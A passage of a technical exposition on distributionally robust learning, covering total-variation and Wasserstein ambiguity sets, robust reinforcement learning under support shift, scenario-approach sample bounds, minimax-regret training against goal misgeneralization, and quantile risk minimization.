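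If $P'$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, the removed mass has to go where $P$ already has some, so the essential supremum replaces the supremum:

$$\delta\,\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{z\sim P}L(z)+(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\delta}(L).$$

Kuhn and colleagues give both formulas and attribute the restricted one to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro. (A sentence of commentary in the survey has the mass leaving the high-loss scenarios, but the proof takes it from the lowest.)

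For predictor $f$ and $\delta=0.1$, the lowest risk is at A, whose probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Without the restriction, the removed 0.1 goes to C:

$$0.6\times0.1+0.3\times0.3+0.1\times0.9=0.24.$$

With the restriction it goes to B:

$$0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.3=0.18.$$

The gap of 0.06 is $\delta$ times the difference between the supremum and the essential supremum, $0.1\times(0.9-0.3)$. This formula holds at every radius, so for small $\delta$ the two versions are close even if the supremum and essential supremum are far apart. Predictor $g$ scores 0.4 throughout.

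| $\delta$ | $f$, any alternative within $\delta$ | $f$, absolutely continuous only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Without the restriction, $g$ becomes the better predictor once $\delta$ exceeds 0.3. With it, $f$ is better at every radius.

The restricted version has a jump at probability zero that the Kullback–Leibler ball avoids. If C has probability 0.001 instead of 0, absolute continuity no longer keeps its probability at 0, and the worst alternative can raise it to 0.101. The value at $\delta=0.1$ then jumps from 0.18 to 0.241. Moving mass to a rare scenario adds as much total variation distance as moving the same mass to a common one, so only the absolute continuity requirement distinguishes rare scenarios from impossible ones.

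### Moving mass through space

Unlike a $\phi$-divergence, the Wasserstein distance depends on how similar two scenarios are. In the 1-Wasserstein distance, the simplest version, moving mass $m$ over distance $d$ contributes $md$ to the total, whatever probability $P$ gives the destination. A ball of radius $r > 0$ around $P$ therefore contains distributions that give a new scenario at distance $d$ from the support of $P$ a weight of roughly $\min(r/d, 1)$.

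Suppose A and B are at distance 1 from each other and C is at distance 2 from both, and let $r=0.2$. The worst alternative moves 0.1 of probability from A to C, and the largest expected risk of $f$ is 0.24. If C were at distance 20, moving probability from A to C would raise the risk by only 0.04 per unit of work, while moving it from A to B would raise it by 0.2. The worst alternative would then move 0.2 from A to B and none to C, for an expected risk of 0.20. Total variation is the special case in which every two scenarios are at distance 1.

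A Wasserstein ball can reach a new hospital, but how much it protects patients there depends on how far from the training data the modeller has placed that hospital.

Some of the mass can travel very far. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the scenarios fill a Euclidean space and the loss is convex with a steepest slope of $\Lambda$, the largest expected loss over the ball is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]+r\Lambda.$$

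The alternative distributions that approach this value move a share $q$ of the mass over a distance $r/q$, for ever smaller $q$. The supremum of such a loss is infinite unless the loss is constant, but the Wasserstein objective stays finite because distant scenarios can receive only a little weight.

A stricter version, the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball, forbids any part of the mass to move further than $r$. On a bounded, closed set of scenarios, and for a suitably regular loss, the largest expected loss is then

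$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|z'-z\|\le r}L(z')\Big].$$

This is the objective of adversarial training with closed balls, provided that the distance between examples with different labels is infinite. Bungert and colleagues also describe adversarial training as a distributionally robust problem. Adversarial training reaches altered images that have probability zero under the data distribution, which no Kullback–Leibler ball around that distribution can do.

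### Ambiguity sets around observed data

The ability to reach new scenarios matters a great deal when $P$ is the distribution of a finite sample. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around $P$ contains the true distribution with probability zero if the true distribution is continuous. This is because a continuous distribution gives probability zero to the sampled points, where $P$ has all its weight. For the same reason, the total variation distance between the two is 1, the maximum, however large the sample. A Wasserstein ball can contain both, since each sampled point is close to others that the true distribution might produce.

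*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) concludes that divergence sets with infinite limiting growth leave out too many relevant distributions. That is a fair criticism if the set is meant to contain the true distribution, but a set can give a useful bound without containing it. Kuhn and colleagues cite results by Lam and by Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong in which the largest expected loss over a small divergence ball around the sample is an asymptotically valid upper confidence bound on the true expected loss. These results concern sampling error, the difference between the sample and the distribution it came from, so they do not extend to a hospital whose patients come from a different distribution.

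The same limit applies to methods that work with whole domains. GroupDRO, a common training method, uses all mixtures of the observed domains' distributions as its ambiguity set. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the domain risks, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the observed domain with the highest risk. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that this set excludes shifts beyond such mixtures. GroupDRO can work very well for groups present in training. Jeong et al. report that on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 39.2% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.7%.

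Jeong and colleagues propose a larger set. They train a separate classifier head for each domain on top of shared features, and include the risk of every head on every domain, which gives $m^2$ risks for $m$ domains. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose further, to 89.4%. However, each risk is an average over data from an observed domain, so the larger set adds cases where one domain's classifier is applied to another domain, but no new distribution of data. They reasonably caution that simply enlarging an ambiguity set can make a model overly pessimistic.

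### States that training never reaches

In reinforcement learning, the choice of ambiguity set also affects what an agent can learn. At each step the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and a transition distribution gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An agent trained in a simulator may later face slightly different transition distributions, so robust methods maximise the expected total reward under the worst distributions in an ambiguity set around the simulator's.

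*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies total-variation balls of radius $\rho$ without assuming absolute continuity. Earlier theoretical work on such balls had made this assumption, often implicitly through the definition of the distance. Without this assumption, the worst transitions can lead to states that the agent never visited in training. The paper calls this problem "support shift" and proves that it can make learning impossible.

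Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a bad state, which gives none. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the agent always stays there. From the bad state at the second step, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$, which is at least $\rho$. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

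The two versions produce identical training data because the agent never sees the bad state. But the worst transitions move it there with probability $\rho$, and from then on the choice of action matters. The wrong choice lowers the expected reward per episode by $\rho(p-q)$. With $\rho=0.1$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.2$, the robust value is 2.79 with the right action and 2.72 with the wrong one. No algorithm can do better than guess, and the loss doesn't shrink with more training. Lu and colleagues prove that, for suitable problems of this kind, the total shortfall in robust value over $K$ episodes of length $H$ is at least of order $\rho HK$.

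Requiring absolute continuity would remove the difficulty, because no permitted transition could leave the good state and the robust value would be 3 for every policy and every radius. But the agent would have nothing to learn about the bad state and no protection if it ended up there.

The difficulty comes from a lack of data, since an agent that can query the simulator at any state and action can solve these problems efficiently. It remains even when the probability of reaching the bad state in training is positive but very small. Lu and colleagues change the example so that the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$ in training. Every state is then in the support, but with $H=30$ the agent would need about a billion steps on average to see the bad state once. They also report an essential flaw in the proof of an earlier paper by Dong and colleagues (2022), which had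 claimed that learning is efficient whenever the training transitions have full support. Full support therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust policy can be learned efficiently, even though it makes the supremum and essential supremum of a continuous risk equal.

### An assumption that restores learning

Lu and colleagues recover efficient learning by assuming that the lowest robust value of any starting state is zero. The total-variation formula shows why this helps. With rewards in place of losses, the worst transition removes mass $\rho$ from the most valuable next states and places it on the least valuable one. If that state has value zero, the moved mass contributes nothing, and

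$$\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V]=(1-\rho)\inf_{P'\le P/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V],$$

where $V$ is the value of the next state. On the right, $P'$ ranges over distributions that give no state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times its training probability. All of them are absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and none can make a very rare state common. The agent no longer has to know how to act in states it cannot reach.

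The assumption holds if there are fail states with zero reward that the agent can never leave, such as a robot that has broken down. It fails in the two-state example, because the agent can recover from the bad state. Under the assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value after a number of episodes of order

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

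up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. At $\rho=0$ this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Adding an artificial fail state to a problem so that the algorithm can be applied changes the robust objective. Lu and colleagues note that the addition changes nothing without robustness, because the agent never enters the new state. In the robust version of the two-state example, the worst transition would send the agent to the fail state instead of the bad one, and the robust value would drop from 2.79 to 2.71. The problem becomes learnable only because the action in the bad state no longer affects that value. An agent trained this way would be more pessimistic about leaving the good state and no better at recovering.

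Later papers have mostly applied the approach to more kinds of problems. Lu and colleagues list 2025 work by He and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues on ambiguity sets other than total-variation balls. They also list another paper by Ghosh and colleagues on problems with too many states to tabulate. Zheng and Lin and, separately, Farhat and colleagues extended the approach to games with several players.

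The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper adds a game in which the agent faces both an opponent and uncertain transitions, again under the zero-value assumption. It also adds an application to stock control, where customer demand may differ from the training data. The stock-control model includes an emergency state with zero reward that the system never leaves, so the assumption holds by construction. Such a state is plausible for a business that closes after a severe shortage, but less so for one that can reorder and recover.

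## What a finite sample of domains can show

In practice, a developer can measure a predictor's risk in only finitely many domains. Suppose $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are independent draws from $Q$. The sampled maximum is the largest risk among them:

$$\hat R_m(f)=\max_{i\le m}R^{e_i}(f).$$

It can serve as an estimate of the supremum or of the essential supremum, but more draws bring it closer only to the second.

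### The sampled maximum of a fixed predictor

Fix a predictor $f$ before drawing any domains, and let $M$ be its essential supremum, which we take to be finite. An extra draw can raise the sampled maximum but never lower it. The sampled maximum also never exceeds $M$, with probability one, because each draw has risk above $M$ with probability zero and a union of countably many null sets is null. For any $t<M$, a single draw has risk above $t$ with some positive probability $\delta$, so

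$$\Pr\big(\hat R_m(f)\le t\big)=(1-\delta)^m,$$

which tends to 0 as $m$ grows. The sampled maximum therefore rises to the essential supremum with probability one, even if the supremum is much larger.

In the three-domain example, C never appears in draws from $Q$, so the sampled maximum of $f$ settles at 0.3. If C had probability 0.001, the sampled maximum would eventually reach 0.9, but it would take 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing C at least once.

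Training on a sample of domains also minimises an essential supremum, though not the one under $Q$. The empirical distribution gives each of the $m$ sampled domains probability $1/m$ (if they are distinct) and every other domain probability zero. Its essential supremum is the sampled maximum, which is what GroupDRO minimises when the groups are the observed domains. If $Q$ is uniform over rotation angles, the unsampled angles are a null set of the empirical distribution but have probability one under $Q$. (Some methods smooth the observed risks to extrapolate beyond the largest one.)

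### How often a new domain is worse

Now draw one more domain from $Q$. By symmetry, the new domain is no more likely than any of the other $m$ to have the highest risk of all, so its risk exceeds the sampled maximum with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

This bound holds for any $Q$ and any fixed predictor. It is the simplest case of a more general bound in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025). The paper connects the general bound to conformal prediction, a method that uses past data to build sets that contain a new observation with a chosen probability. If we discard the $r$ highest risks and take the largest of the rest, the bound becomes $(r+1)/(m+1)$.

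Eastwood and colleagues tested a wildlife classifier at 48 cameras, and its highest risk at any camera was 5.25. If another camera came from the same distribution, the classifier's risk there would exceed 5.25 with probability at most 1/49, or about 2%. With five hospitals instead of 48 cameras, the bound would be 1/6.

These figures average over the luck of the original draw. For a guarantee about the sample in hand, define the violation probability $V$ as the share of domains, weighted by $Q$, whose risk exceeds the sampled maximum. $V$ can be larger than $\varepsilon$ only if all $m$ draws missed the worst $\varepsilon$ share of domains, so

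$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For 48 cameras, this means that with 95% confidence at most 6.1% of new cameras have a risk above 5.25. Neither bound limits how far above 5.25 their risks can be.

### Predictors trained on the sampled domains

The symmetry argument fails if the developer used the same domains to choose the predictor. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains, for every finite set of rotation angles, a lookup table with risk 0 at those angles and risk 1 at all others. Each table's risk has an essential supremum of 1 under a uniform $Q$, and a single fresh draw would almost surely have risk 1. But training would select the table for the sampled angles, and its maximum risk over those angles is 0.

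The scenario approach, a method from robust optimization and control engineering, gives guarantees for restricted families of predictors. It takes a requirement that should hold for every value of an uncertain quantity and imposes it at $N$ sampled values. For a model with a vector of weights $w$, this means solving

$$\min_{w,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^{e_i}(w)\le t\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,N.$$

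The smallest feasible $t$ is the sampled maximum. With $k$ weights, there are $d=k+1$ decision variables, including $t$. The classical results require the risk to be convex in $w$, which is true of a linear model with a convex loss but not of a typical neural network.

In a convex problem, at most $d$ of the sampled domains are support domains, meaning that removing any one of them would change the solution. If a new domain has risk above $t$ under the trained predictor, it must be a support domain of the enlarged problem with $N+1$ domains. At most $d$ of these $N+1$ domains are support domains, and each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new domain's risk exceeds $t$ is at most $d/(N+1)$. For a fixed predictor, $t$ is the only decision variable, so $d=1$ and the bound is again $1/(N+1)$.

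Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the whole distribution of the violation probability:

$$\Pr(V>\varepsilon)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than $d$ successes in $N$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. No better bound can hold for all convex problems, because this one is exact whenever the number of support domains is $d$ with probability one.

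A linear model with nine weights has $d=10$. To be 99.999% confident that at most 1% of new domains have risk above the trained value of $t$, a developer needs 2,942 sampled domains. The previous bound required 8,675. Confidence is cheap in this formula. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, use a simpler sufficient condition,

$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big),$$

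where $\beta$ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. It asks for 4,303 domains in the same case, and making $\beta$ ten times smaller adds only 461. Their controller, which they test on a model of a Boeing 747, builds scenarios by drawing at random from a buffer of its own past prediction errors. No single error in a scenario can therefore be larger than the largest one in the buffer, however many scenarios the controller draws. An adaptive version adds new errors as it runs.

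The binomial bound gives no guarantee for models large enough that $d > N$, because the sum then covers every possible number of successes and equals 1. A linear model with 1,000 weights trained on 243 cameras is one example. The bound also assumes that each domain's risk is known exactly. If every estimated risk is within $\eta$ of the true one, the estimated maximum is within $\eta$ of the true sampled maximum.

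### When training on more domains reaches the right optimum

For each fixed predictor, the sampled maximum converges to the essential supremum. But the lookup tables show that the lowest sampled maximum over a family of predictors may not converge to the lowest essential supremum. Convergence of these lowest values is called consistency.

Assif and colleagues restate a 2018 consistency theorem by Ramponi. They assume that $Q$ has full support and that the risk is lower semicontinuous, so the essential supremum equals the worst case. The theorem then has two conditions. The risk must be convex in the decision variables. And for some sample size there must be a positive probability that the sampled maximum is weakly coercive, which means that for any bound, the decisions with a sampled maximum below it all lie in some closed and bounded set. The second condition stops the optimum from drifting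 off to infinity, and it holds automatically if the set of allowed decisions is itself closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the sampled optimum converges to the true one with probability one. (The restatement prints this probability as 0, which is a misprint.)

The paper also gives an example of how sampling can fail when the decision set is unbounded. The decision is any real number $x$, and the domain is a number $\theta$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The cost is 0 if $x\ge\theta$, $-1$ if $x\le\theta-1$, and $x-\theta$ in between. (The paper has $\theta-x$ in the middle case, which would make the cost jump.) For every $x$, the domains with $\theta\le x$ have positive probability and cost 0, so the supremum and the essential supremum are both 0. But for any finite sample, a decision one unit below the smallest sampled $\theta$ costs $-1$ in every sampled domain. The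 sampled optimum is therefore $-1$ at every sample size, while the true optimum is 0.

This decision has a small violation probability because its loss exceeds $-1$ only in domains with $\theta$ below the smallest sampled value, whose total probability averages $1/(m+1)$. More samples make violations rarer but don't reduce the error in the optimal value.

The loss in this example is not convex in $x$, so it violates both of Ramponi's conditions. A convex example shows that convexity alone is not enough. Let each domain be a number $z$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and let every input in that domain equal $z$ and have a positive label. The predictor is a single weight $w\ge0$ with the hinge loss $\max(0,1-wz)$, which is standard for linear classifiers. For every $w$, the loss approaches 1 as $z$ approaches 0, so the essential supremum is 1. But a weight of $1/\min_i z_i$ makes the loss 0 in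 every sampled domain. Limiting the weight to at most 100 restores consistency, though convergence is slow. With ten domains, the sampled optimum is 0 about 90% of the time, and with 1,000 it averages about 0.90.

Assif and colleagues identify what goes wrong in both examples. Let $y^*$ be the lowest achievable worst-case risk and consider

$$p_*(\varepsilon)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)>y^*-\varepsilon\big).$$

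The quantity $p_*(\varepsilon)$ is the infimum, over all predictors, of the probability that a predictor's risk on one random domain exceeds $y^*-\varepsilon$. If $p_*(\varepsilon)=0$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, then with probability one the sampled optimum does not converge to $y^*$. A closed and bounded decision set rules this out, provided the risk is lower semicontinuous in the decision and the domain jointly.

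The same quantity gives a sample size for nonconvex problems. Suppose the set of domains is closed and bounded and that $K$ representative predictors are enough for every predictor's risk to be within $\varepsilon/4$ of a representative's risk in all domains. Then the sampled optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of $y^*$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ once

$$m\ge\frac{1}{p_*(\varepsilon/4)}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+\ln K\Big).$$

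The proof bounds the chance that a random sample fails to expose a given representative, then sums these bounds over all $K$ representatives. The required sample size grows only logarithmically with the size of the predictor family, but it can be enormous when $p_*$ is small.

Convexity is not necessary for consistency either. *Ergodic Approach to Robust Optimization and Infinite Programming Problems* (Pérez-Aros, 2019) proves that sampled optimal values converge to the optimal value of the problem whose constraints must hold almost surely. The main conditions are that this problem is feasible and that near-optimal solutions of the sampled problems eventually stay in a compact region. For domain risks, the limit is the lowest essential supremum, whether or not $Q$ has full support. The draws need not be independent. For instance, a developer could start at a random rotation angle and keep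 turning by one radian, because the resulting angles spread evenly around the circle without repeating.

### From a violation probability to the worst case

To turn a bound on how often risk exceeds $t$ into a bound on the worst case, we need to know how narrow a peak in the risk can be. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, capture this with a uniform level-set bound. For each predictor, let

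$$p(f,\delta)=\Pr_{e\sim Q}\Big(R^e(f)>\sup_{e'\in\mathcal E}R^{e'}(f)-\delta\Big)$$

be the probability of drawing a domain whose risk is within $\delta$ of the worst case. A function $h$ is a uniform level-set bound if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$h(\varepsilon)\ge\sup\Big\{\delta\ge0:\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}p(f,\delta)\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

In other words, for every predictor and any $\delta > h(\varepsilon)$, the domains whose risk is within $\delta$ of the worst case have total probability above $\varepsilon$. So if a predictor's risk exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its worst-case risk is at most $t+h(\varepsilon)$. If its worst-case risk were higher, we could choose a $\delta > h(\varepsilon)$ small enough that every domain with risk within $\delta$ of the worst case had risk above $t$. Those domains would have total probability above $\varepsilon$, contradicting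 the assumption.

A simple way to find $h$ is to strengthen the two conditions that make the supremum and essential supremum equal. Continuity becomes the assumption that every predictor's risk changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between domains. Full support becomes the assumption that every ball of radius $r$ has probability at least $g(r)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. Then $h(\varepsilon)=L\,g^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ works.

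For the rotated digits classifier with risk $0.1+0.4(1-\cos\theta)$, the steepest slope is 0.4 per radian, and under a uniform $Q$ a ball of radius $r$ has probability $r/\pi$, so $h(\varepsilon)=0.4\pi\varepsilon$. With 300 sampled angles, we can be 95% confident that the violation probability is at most 0.01, and therefore that the worst-case risk is at most about 0.013 above the sampled maximum. The same 0.013 margin applies to a trained linear model with $d=10$ and 2,942 sampled angles, if 0.4 bounds the slope for every choice of weights. A developer must know the slope limit in advance, because a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow peak between the sampled angles.

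Some allowance is always needed when the worst domains form a null set. This classifier's risk reaches 0.9 only at the angle $\pi$, so its sampled maximum is below 0.9 with probability one at every sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues make the same point about feasibility with an example in which the correct answer is 0, but the sampled problem returns the smallest of the sampled positive numbers, which almost surely violates the original constraints.

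The size of the allowance depends heavily on dimension. If domains fill an $n$-dimensional space, a ball of radius $r$ has probability of order $r^n$, so halving the allowance takes roughly $2^n$ times as many samples. This factor is two for rotation angles and about a million for domains with 20 independent settings.

### Missing the worst point in many dimensions

Assif and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each domain is a point $\theta$ in the cube $[-1,1]^n$. Let $s$ be the largest absolute value of the coordinates of $\theta$. The decision is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the cost is $xs-s^2$. For each $x$, the worst case is at $s=x/2$, where the cost is $x^2/4$. The best decision is therefore $x=0$, with a worst-case cost of 0.

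The supremum and essential supremum are equal here, because the cost is continuous and the uniform distribution on the cube has full support. The decision set is also closed and bounded and the cost is convex in $x$, so Ramponi's theorem guarantees convergence. But for every $x$, the worst points have all their coordinates within 0.5 of zero. A uniform draw lands in that region with probability $2^{-n}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for $n=100$, so a sample of any feasible size would almost certainly contain no such point.

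With a million samples, Assif and colleagues report an average error in the optimal value of 0.25 for $n=20$ and about 0.5 for $n=50$. They describe these errors as 12.5% and 25% of the cost's range, which they take to be $-1$ to 1. But the cost never exceeds 0.25, so the errors are about 20% and 40% of the actual range.

The cost never falls as $x$ rises, so $x=0$ always solves the sampled problem, and the optimal value is minus the square of the smallest sampled $s$. A draw has $s\le u$ with probability $u^n$, so the smallest $s$ among $m$ draws is roughly $m^{-1/n}$ and the error in the optimal value is roughly $m^{-2/n}$. With a million draws, the error is about 0.25 at $n=20$, 0.58 at $n=50$ and 0.76 at $n=100$. Reducing it to 0.01 at $n=20$ would take about $10^{20}$ draws.

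In this example, sampling finds the best $x$ but gets its worst-case cost wrong. That error can lead to a bad decision when there are other options. Suppose another option has a cost of $-0.1$ in every domain. It is better than $x=0$ in the worst case, but at $n=20$ a million samples would give $x=0$ an apparent worst-case cost of about $-0.25$, making it look like the better choice.

The level-set bound is too loose to be useful at this dimension. The cost changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and a ball of radius $r$ around a corner of the cube has probability $(r/2)^n$, so $h(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon^{1/n}$. For $n=20$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ this is about 2, which is more than the range of the cost. The guarantee on the violation probability still holds, so a new draw has only about a one-in-a-million chance of a higher cost than the sampled maximum.

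### Searching for bad domains in simulators

A developer with a simulator can use an algorithm to search for domains where the current predictor or agent does badly and train on those, rather than relying on random sampling to find them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compared this kind of search with random sampling in small simulated mazes. They studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

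In one environment, a mouse should find a piece of cheese, which is in the top left corner of most training mazes. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does as well as one that has learned to find cheese. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in the remaining share $\alpha$ of training mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers varied $\alpha$ and then tested the agents on mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

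The search methods aim to minimise the largest regret, which is the difference between the best achievable expected reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. Under a plain worst-case objective, an adversary that minimises reward could keep choosing mazes where walls cut the cheese off completely, since every agent scores zero there. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them.

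Their theory shows why good average performance is not enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average in training, so when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average may produce that agent. But an agent that observes the whole maze can in principle have zero regret in every maze, so any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible maximum regret has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze. This maximum is taken over all possible mazes, including any that have probability zero in training.

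The experiments used three training methods. Domain randomization draws mazes at random and maximises the average reward. Prioritized level replay also draws mazes at random, but keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096 and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the mazes in its buffer. In the cheese environment, domain randomization produced corner-seeking agents until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. The methods that search for high-regret mazes all worked at 1%, and some worked at lower values. In a second environment, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, domain randomization already worked at 1%. When the researchers supplied the exact best achievable reward for each maze, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to 0.001%. The search methods took about twice as long to train in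 the two cheese environments, 80 minutes rather than 40.

Domain randomization had enough examples at $\alpha=1\%$ but still failed. At 128 steps per maze, 200 million training steps cover about 1.6 million mazes, and the cheese would have been away from the corner in roughly 16,000 of them. A sampled maximum would have reflected the failures almost immediately, but the average gave them too little weight. At $\alpha=0.001\%$ there would have been only about 16 such mazes, so finding and reusing them matters much more.

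At $\alpha=0$, the mazes that distinguish the two goals are a null set of the training distribution. Replay can't find them because it only reuses mazes that random sampling has already produced, so it has the same limit as the sampled maximum. ACCEL's ordinary edits can't find them either, because they never move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that do move it, ACCEL could prevent the failure even at $\alpha=0$. Search can therefore reach domains that the essential supremum ignores, but only if its steps can lead to them.

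Search also depends on correctly identifying bad domains. In the third environment, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training mazes usually have many chests and few keys. When ACCEL had to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest reward so far, it did worse than domain randomization. Agents rarely scored well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimated regret in those mazes was too low and the search passed over them. In the cheese environment, some agents that did well overall still failed to reach the cheese in some positions. A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because unlike random sampling it gives no bound on how often a new domain will be worse.

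## Ignoring improbable domains as well as those of probability zero

Training with the essential supremum is often as cautious as training for the worst case, because it still gives full weight to very rare domains, and the domains of probability zero that it ignores often have neighbours that are almost as bad. A less cautious objective lets the bound on the risk fail with a small positive probability. Eastwood and colleagues use such an objective for whole domains, and Robey and colleagues use one for perturbations of single inputs.

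### Quantile risk

For a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the quantile risk of a predictor is

$$q_\alpha(f)=\inf\{t:\Pr_{e\sim Q}(R^e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Quantile risk minimization picks the predictor with the lowest $q_\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, $q_\alpha$ is by definition the essential supremum $M$, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median risk. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $q_\alpha$ rises to $M$, because for any $t<M$ the domains with risk above $t$ have some positive probability $\delta$, so $q_\alpha$ is at least $t$ once $\alpha>1-\delta$.

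In the three-domain example with C at probability 0.001, predictor $f$ has an essential supremum of 0.9 but a quantile risk of 0.3 at $\alpha=0.99$. Predictor $g$ has 0.4 under both, so $f$ is the better choice under quantile risk. The quantile risk of $f$ still jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, but only once the probability of C passes 0.01. The developer sets this threshold by choosing $\alpha$, which seems much better than having it at zero, where no amount of data can settle whether a domain's probability is above it.

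How much ignoring improbable domains lowers the risk bound depends on the predictor. For the rotated digits classifier with risk $0.1+0.4(1-\cos\theta)$, the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk under a uniform $Q$ is $0.1+0.4(1-\cos\pi\alpha)$. Discarding the worst tenth of the angles lowers the bound only from 0.9 to 0.88, because the risk is high over a wide range of angles. For the ordinary wildlife classifier of Eastwood and colleagues, discarding the worst tenth of the test cameras lowers the bound from 5.25 to 2.73.

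They interpret $\alpha$ as the probability that the bound will hold in a new domain, which requires training and future domains to be independent draws from $Q$. They admit this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest picking 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training with the desired $\alpha$, and then deploying to all US hospitals. This is a sensible design, though it would not cover hospitals that open later.

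### Empirical quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of a predictor's risk from its training domains. Each step of their algorithm, EQRM, does the following:

1. Compute the average loss $L_i$ in each of the $m$ training domains.
2. Replace each $L_i$ with a small Gaussian bell curve centred on it and average the curves. The default width is $h=(4/3m)^{0.2}\,\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $L_i$.
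3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile $q$ of the smoothed distribution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, $q$ solves
$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\Big(\frac{q-L_i}{h}\Big)=\alpha.$$
4. Change the model's weights in the direction that lowers $q$ fastest.

Differentiating the equation for $q$ shows what the last step does. Write $z_i=(q-L_i)/h$ and let $w_i$ be the height of the standard normal curve at $z_i$, rescaled so that the $w_i$ sum to one. Then

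$$\nabla q=\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i+\Big(\sum_i w_iz_i\Big)\nabla h.$$

The first term lowers the risks, with most weight on domains whose risk is close to the quantile. At high $\alpha$, the second term narrows the spread of the risks.

### The smoothed quantile has no upper limit

Suppose five training domains have risks 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Without smoothing, the quantile is 0.5 for every $\alpha$ above 0.8. The smoothed quantile is 0.54 at $\alpha=0.9$, 0.71 at $\alpha=0.99$ and 0.90 at $\alpha=0.9999$. At $\alpha=1-10^{-6}$ it is 1.04, although risk under the 0–1 loss cannot exceed 1.

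The growth comes from the Gaussian curves, which give positive probability to every range of values, however high. Since every $L_i$ is at least the smallest training risk $L_{\min}$,

$$q\ \ge\ L_{\min}+h\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ tends to infinity as $\alpha$ tends to 1. So although the exact quantile tends to the essential supremum, its smoothed estimate tends to infinity unless all the training risks are equal.

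With this smoothing, the algorithm puts equal risks across training domains ahead of low risks when $\alpha$ is near 1. If some predictor has the same risk $r$ in every training domain, its smoothed quantile is $r$ at every $\alpha$. The best predictor must do at least as well, so for non-negative losses its $h$ is at most $r/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, which tends to 0 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A variant that fits a single Gaussian minimises $\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the mean training risk. Once $1-\alpha$ falls below about $10^{-10}$, this variant prefers a predictor with a risk of 0.5 in every domain to one with risks 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, whereas minimising the sampled maximum always favours the latter.

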